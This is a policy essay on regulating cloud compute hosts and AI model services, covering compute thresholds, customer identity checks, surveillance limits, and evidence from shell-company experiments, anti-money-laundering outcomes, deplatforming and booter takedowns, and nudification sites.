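A customer that reaches 10²⁵ operations, the threshold the European Union uses for developers, is spending $17 million, so confirming its identity would add almost nothing to the bill. At 10²³, the rule would apply to university laboratories and small start-ups. It would even apply to Marlpit if the host counted total use at the chips' maximum speed, since eight H100s running continuously pass 10²³ operations in about five months. The government would then receive a report about a photo editor, with no information about its use to undress a classmate in a picture.

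David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects even to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic wrote, because it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he later put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the threshold.

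Anthropic's figures weaken that comparison. If models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶, a threshold of 10²⁵ is within a factor of ten of them, though other companies' models may be larger. Sacks has a stronger point about cost, but he means the cost of safety duties on developers. Recording the name of a customer that spends $17 million is far less of a burden than legally requiring that customer to test its models and publish safety plans.

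A revenue test could protect small companies from those heavier duties. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian Reason Foundation approves of SB 53's combination of 10²⁶ operations and, for large developers, $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test makes sense for a safety law, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a host's reports, because an unfamiliar new developer may have no revenue.

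Heim and Egan suggest a lighter way to monitor use below the threshold. Every six months, hosts would tell the Commerce Department how much computing power customers in each region had contracted for. The totals would be anonymous, so they would reveal a trend but not the developer behind it. The evidence from 2026 favours combining the two approaches. Hosts would verify and record the identity of customers whose total use passes about 10²⁵, and would report only regional totals below that. The government would not treat crossing that line as a sign of danger.

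### Which duties fit, and where looking becomes surveillance

An access provider can carry out a court order to block a site or identify a subscriber, but it is badly placed to judge what anyone sent. A web host can examine and remove a named item, so notice and takedown suits web hosts despite the errors it produces.

An IaaS host can reasonably be required to check the identities of large customers, keep accurate records of chip-hours and answer specific, well-supported complaints. When the classmate writes, the host can forward her evidence without her name, ask Marlpit to explain and, if the evidence is strong, suspend the account. A duty to prevent abusive pictures would require the host to inspect things it does not normally see. Shared liability is also hard to justify if the host's only connection to the product is the rent it collects.

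A managed model service can owe considerably more. It runs the model, receives each request and can refuse it, so it could comply with a duty to filter plainly abusive requests. But it usually doesn't know who the end user is, and a request that looks harmless may be part of a harmful project, so a duty to stop every misuse would be unrealistic.

Heim and Egan argue that controls based on billing don't sacrifice privacy, because hosts already collect the information. This is mostly right about chip-hours. It is less convincing about detailed measurements from inside the machines, some of which could expose details of a customer's data, as Heim and colleagues warn. Sending billing records to the government also puts them to a new use, even if the host learns nothing new.

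Some hosts also have a conflict of interest. Google and Microsoft rent computing to AI developers and develop AI themselves. A duty to study customers' training runs closely would give them a reason to learn when a competitor was preparing a new model and roughly how large it was. An outside auditor, or strict limits on which employees see the data, would reduce the danger.

The law could require managed services to check requests without requiring them to build files on the people who send them. A program that refuses to digitally undress a classmate doesn't need to know the user's name or keep his other requests. If the law made the service store every prompt for years in case somebody complained, the service would collect the private questions of millions of people to investigate a few.

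For IaaS hosts, the line comes earlier, when the host opens the customer's machine. A court can order a search of Marlpit's files because someone has given evidence against Marlpit, but a general duty to look for undressing software would require searches without evidence against any particular customer. The host could not tell from outside which of its image services was making nudes, so it would have to open all of them, including the one that handles the hospital's heart scans.

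## Whether customer checks and cut-offs stop determined users

A host can keep accurate records of chip-hours and still have a false name on the account. Identity checks fail if a customer who wants to hide can pass them, and closing an account doesn't stop a customer who can open another one elsewhere. Researchers have little direct evidence on either point for cloud hosts, but they know much more about banks, the agents who set up companies, and websites that lost their suppliers.

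### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can open a bank account or sign a contract for GPUs. International standards require the agents who create such companies to establish who really owns them. To test whether agents do this, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used false names to ask them for companies.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes both rounds of the experiment. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed almost 3,800 agents in more than 170 jurisdictions. In each email they asked for a company that would limit the customer's liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential, and they asked which identity documents the agent needed. They randomly varied the customer's nationality and other signs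 of risk, and approached each agent again at least three months later. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails.

| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for an authenticated copy of photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

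In the first round, 22% of the agents who replied were willing to form a company without any identification. BYU News reports that nearly half of agents failed to collect the identification the law requires, but that figure seems to include agents who accepted an ordinary copy.

The number of agents a determined customer has to try matters more to him than these percentages. On average, he needed 11 emails in the first round and 10 in the second to get an offer of an untraceable company. It took more than 25 emails in offshore financial centres, where agents were stricter, and about ten in rich countries. Most American agents ignored the emails, but over 40% of those who replied asked for no identification.

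The two rounds used different lists of agents, so the small decline in compliance may not reflect a real change. But compliance did not clearly improve over ten years of stricter rules. The experiment measured what agents said they would require, and some might still have asked for a passport before completing a sale.

Agents also paid little attention to risk. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that agents replied less often to customers who suggested corruption, but were also less likely to follow the identification rules with them. Offers to pay extra also reduced compliance. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the researchers formed real shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks treated companies that looked like fronts for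 corruption or terrorism almost the same as those that looked harmless. The amount of money on offer also made little difference, which suggests that the banks were following a routine rather than weighing profit against risk.

Egan and Heim's scheme asks hosts to recognise high-risk customers, but a host's staff could collect every document on the list and still overlook what the documents suggest. The scheme also relies on checking customers against government registries, which can be wrong. For example, the British company register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, whose country of residence was "Heaven", at a time when it did not ask owners for proof of identity.

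### What banks' checks recover and cost

Banks have verified customers and reported suspicious payments for decades, so their record suggests what a mature system can achieve. Measured by the share of illicit money captured, it achieves very little. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) cites a United Nations estimate that authorities capture 0.2% of illicit money and a Europol figure of 1.1%. It also cites an industry survey in which financial institutions spent $274 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. The researcher Ronald Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), similarly estimates that the rules recover about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion and cost businesses more than $300 billion.

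Defenders of the system reply that seizures are the wrong measure, because rules that deterred every criminal from using banks would leave no criminal money there to seize. The rules also help investigators. In a survey of staff at six American law enforcement agencies, which Judge and Kashyap describe, 72% said they had used financial institutions' reports in existing investigations. The US tax authority says that over three years, more than 83% of the criminal cases it recommended for prosecution had a main suspect who appeared in such a report. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because institutions filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022 alone, so a suspect's name can be in the files without having led anyone to him.

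The reply about deterrence is correct in principle but difficult to test. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* finds no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, which also undermines the 0.2% figure. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, find no evidence that laundering has declined or become harder or more expensive, but they do find evidence that the system helps the police act against criminal enterprises. This makes the case for keeping records stronger than the case for using checks as a barrier. Similar records at a cloud host could help the classmate's lawyer find Marlpit's owner, even if the checks didn't keep her out.

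Banks can also satisfy the rules on paper. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), TD Bank left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over ten years while its compliance programme remained adequate on paper. The bank pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties.

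Customer checks harm some lawful customers, because a cautious bank may close the account of anyone who looks risky. The Regulatory Review summarises work by George Pavlidis, who found that banks drop whole groups of higher-risk clients and that the rules heavily burden charities. The summary does not include a count of closed accounts. In 2026, US regulators proposed rules that would direct banks' attention to the riskiest customers, partly so that fewer harmless ones lose access. A cloud host has the same incentive to drop a foreign student who rents one server, since his fees may not cover the cost of investigating him.

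### How renting computing differs from moving money

A developer that rents 20,000 chips for 60 days to train a model needs its host the whole time, so a host that discovers on day 20 that the customer lied can switch off the machines before the model is finished. Banks have less time to stop a money launderer, because by the time they discover a false name, the payment may have gone through several countries and left nothing to freeze.

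Splitting a large training run among hundreds of small accounts is much harder than it is for a launderer to split $1 million into hundreds of small transfers, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The customer therefore has to place an order that the host's sales staff will notice, and the host has time to ask who owns the company.

Both advantages depend on the size of the job. A customer who needs eight GPUs for an afternoon is more like the launderer, because he can pay with somebody else's card, finish the work and leave. It is also easy to split the running of a finished model between two hosts, since each can run its own copy without exchanging data with the other.

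A bank that freezes an account in time stops the money from leaving, but a cloud host that closes a developer's account cannot recover a finished model the developer has already copied to another machine.

### Kiwi Farms after its suppliers left

The most detailed study of a service losing its suppliers concerns Kiwi Farms, an internet forum whose members harass people, including transgender activists and autistic people. In August 2022 a member falsely reported to the Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders. In response, the activist campaigned to get Cloudflare to stop protecting the forum from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

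Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, collected the forum's 10.1 million public posts and traced what happened as companies withdrew. Cloudflare left on 3 September. The publicity initially brought more visitors, although posting fell by about 20%. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, took over but left two days later, and a third protection company, DiamWall, left on 15 September. The forum was offline from 19 to 26 September. It returned for almost a month, until the network operator Zayo blocked it, and was offline again from 23 to 29 October. It then stayed up for the rest of the year, apart from a disruption in December, hosted by a company that the forum's owner had founded.

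An unusually broad effort by the industry took the forum offline twice, for about a week each time. By the end of 2022, it had also cut the forum's posts, active users and traffic by roughly half. About 87% of casual users had left, but half the core members stayed. The main rival forum gained no significant activity, which suggests that many of the casual users did not move there. Some newcomers joined, and their posts became more toxic during their first few weeks.

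Whether this counts as success depends on who does the harm. Losing the casual users helps a victim a great deal if she suffers mainly from hundreds of people joining in, but she may notice little change if a few dedicated members find her address and organise the campaign. The data end two months after the forum's second return, so the study can't show whether the decline lasted.

Vu and colleagues conclude that pressure on one supplier after another is unlikely to work well unless somebody also stops the people who maintain the site, for example through arrest or a court order. The owner of Kiwi Farms was able and determined to rebuild it, and he controlled the forum's database, so he could put the same posts on new machines. Marlpit's owner could rebuild even more easily, because her image model is a free download and she would need to copy only the website and the customer accounts to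 a new host.

### Police action against sites that sell attacks

Police have repeatedly tried to close "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks for a few dollars a month. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 of them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two access providers, and found only a temporary reduction in attacks. One of the booters soon reopened at a new web address.

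A larger operation began in December 2022. According to Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, police seized the web addresses of the 48 largest booters they could reach, about half of those in operation. In May 2023 they seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which had already lost theirs in the first wave.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost their addresses | 48 | 11 |
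| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear effect |

The 20–40% drop is probably an upper limit, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The second wave had less effect, perhaps because the remaining operators were more committed. They had also learned to prepare. Of the nine booters that police targeted twice, about half had a working site within about an hour of registering a new address.

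The booters that returned after the first wave of closures drew 80–90% fewer visits at their new addresses than at their old ones. But the closures did not reduce demand for long, and attacks recovered because the two largest booters survived both waves and new small ones opened.

Britain's National Crime Agency had more success, though temporary, when it tried to reduce demand. From December 2017 to June 2018 it spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries increased, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Such advertisements reach curious teenagers more easily than the people who run the sites selling attacks.

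These results probably overstate what a GPU host could achieve by cutting off a service. The police seized web addresses, which customers have to know, so the booters lost visitors every time they moved. Marlpit's users never see the name of its GPU host, so most of them will not notice if it changes hosts overnight and keeps its address. If it already rents from two companies, it may not go offline at all.

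### Nudification sites and the companies that serve them

Amazon, Cloudflare and Vercel serve most of the nudification sites that Lakatos examined in 2025 for the publication Indicator and that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed in 2026, so in theory these three companies could interrupt most of the market.

Technology companies do not appear to have jointly withdrawn from these sites the way they did from Kiwi Farms. Indicator reported later in 2025 that many were still serving them, and that five of the ten leading sites used Cloudflare. The ten sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The main address of Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, received 1.98 million, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

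The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 161 million visits to the top ten sites on its own list between December 2025 and February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Its list differed from the earlier one and included face-swapping tools and general photo editors, so the higher count doesn't mean that traffic grew fivefold after October. Still, neither count suggests that the market is shrinking.

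Many of the sites also appear to share operators. The Institute examined 28 of them closely and found at least 12 such groups of web addresses, partly by matching the small icons that browsers display beside a page's title. An operator with several sites can lose one and send its customers to another. But common ownership can also make a host's action more effective. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* found 35 addresses of Clothoff and similar services on a single dedicated server. Whoever ran that server could have interrupted all of them at once, although the sites might soon have reappeared elsewhere. The Institute recommends that infrastructure companies coordinate because these sites can switch providers quickly.

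Payment companies have done more than hosts, with discouraging results. After Bellingcat's reporters contacted them in early 2024, PayPal, Patreon and the game marketplace G2A closed or suspended accounts that were collecting money for Clothoff and related sites. An account at Stripe also stopped working. But the network had disguised its sales as video games and other products, and its salespeople regularly switched payment methods. Clothoff was still drawing traffic in October 2025. By 2026, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, some sites displayed an ordinary card payment page but converted the money to cryptocurrency behind it, making it harder for card companies to identify the seller.

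App stores had a clearer effect on which apps people could find in them. The Institute easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer returned them in June. It did not measure whether the apps' users gave up or switched to a website.

Losing a supplier can occasionally close a site permanently. MrDeepfakes, the largest forum for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025. Its operators said in a notice that a critical service provider had left permanently and that they had lost too much data to continue. If that is true, the lost data probably explains why MrDeepfakes closed and Kiwi Farms did not. Losing data would harm a nudification site much less, because it can make new pictures without the old ones.

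A new site may not need GPUs of its own. Gibson, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification*, studied 20 sites and found several that sold their image generation to other businesses, which could resell it under their own names and at their own prices. Booters have a similar wholesale trade, in which Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers handled 97% of the resale requests they could observe. If nudification is as concentrated, cutting off a few wholesalers from their GPUs would do more than closing dozens of the sites that resell their service. That would require knowing where the wholesalers rent their GPUs, which surveys of web addresses do not reveal.

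A law's time limits also affect whether a cut-off works. AB 621 gives a host 30 days to act on a complaint, while the typical booter that returned after the first wave did so in less than a day. If the host warns Marlpit on the first day, as fairness would suggest, Marlpit has four weeks to arrange a replacement.

### Chinese laboratories and rented chips

A company that trains large models can't easily replace its host. Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

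Halving a laboratory's speed would be a far greater disruption than any booter or forum suffered. A laboratory that releases a major model every six months would produce three in three years instead of six. But Moonshot does not expect to stop, and it would presumably rely more on chips inside China and on methods that need less computing.

The forecast is weak evidence in other ways. The newspaper does not name its sources, and a laboratory may have reasons to exaggerate the damage to officials or play it down to investors. The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, which goes further than the November 2026 export rule. Existing data centres still have time to obtain licences, so nobody can yet compare the forecast with what happened.

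### How many hosts a user can choose from

The cases differ mainly in how much computing the user needs. The suppliers and times in this table are rough judgments, but the differences between the rows are large enough that they would remain even if those judgments were considerably wrong.

| User | Chips needed | Possible suppliers | Time needed to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who makes fake nudes at home | One | None needed if he owns the chip | None |
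| Marlpit | Eight | Very many hosts and resellers | Hours or days |
| A company running a popular chatbot | Hundreds | Fewer, mostly established hosts | Days or weeks |
| A developer training a leading model | Tens of thousands | A handful | Months |

No cut-off can stop the person in the first row from downloading an open image model and running it on his own computer, but the effort this takes can still deter some users. The boy who uploaded the classmate's photograph may have been willing to visit a website and pay a dollar but not to install and configure a model. If so, he resembles the casual users who left Kiwi Farms.

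Identity checks must also be more reliable when a banned customer has more hosts to try. In the second shell company experiment, about 10% of emails led to an offer without identification. Suppose each host wrongly accepts a banned customer at that rate, and the customer applies to all 50 hosts with enough chips. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

| Chance that each host wrongly accepts | Customer gets in somewhere, 5 possible hosts | Customer gets in somewhere, 50 possible hosts |
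|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 64% |

Much better checks would therefore stop nine out of ten customers who have only five hosts to choose from, but most small customers would still find a host that accepted them. The calculation assumes that hosts make independent mistakes. In practice, a shell company that deceives one host will probably deceive others, so having a small number of hosts would be less of an advantage. If hosts warned one another about rejected customers, they would improve the odds of stopping customers in both columns.

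A large developer that loses its host partway through a training run also loses time. Suppose it is 30 days into a 60-day run on 20,000 chips. If it has saved the partly trained model elsewhere and needs three months to find replacement chips, it finishes after five months instead of two. If the only copy was on the host's machines, it has to start again.

More efficient training would weaken this advantage. If new methods let the developer train the same model with a third of the computing, it would need about 6,700 chips for 60 days, and more hosts could supply them. It could also use fewer chips for longer, or buy its own. Cutting off a customer delays a project only while it needs more chips than the customer can easily find elsewhere.
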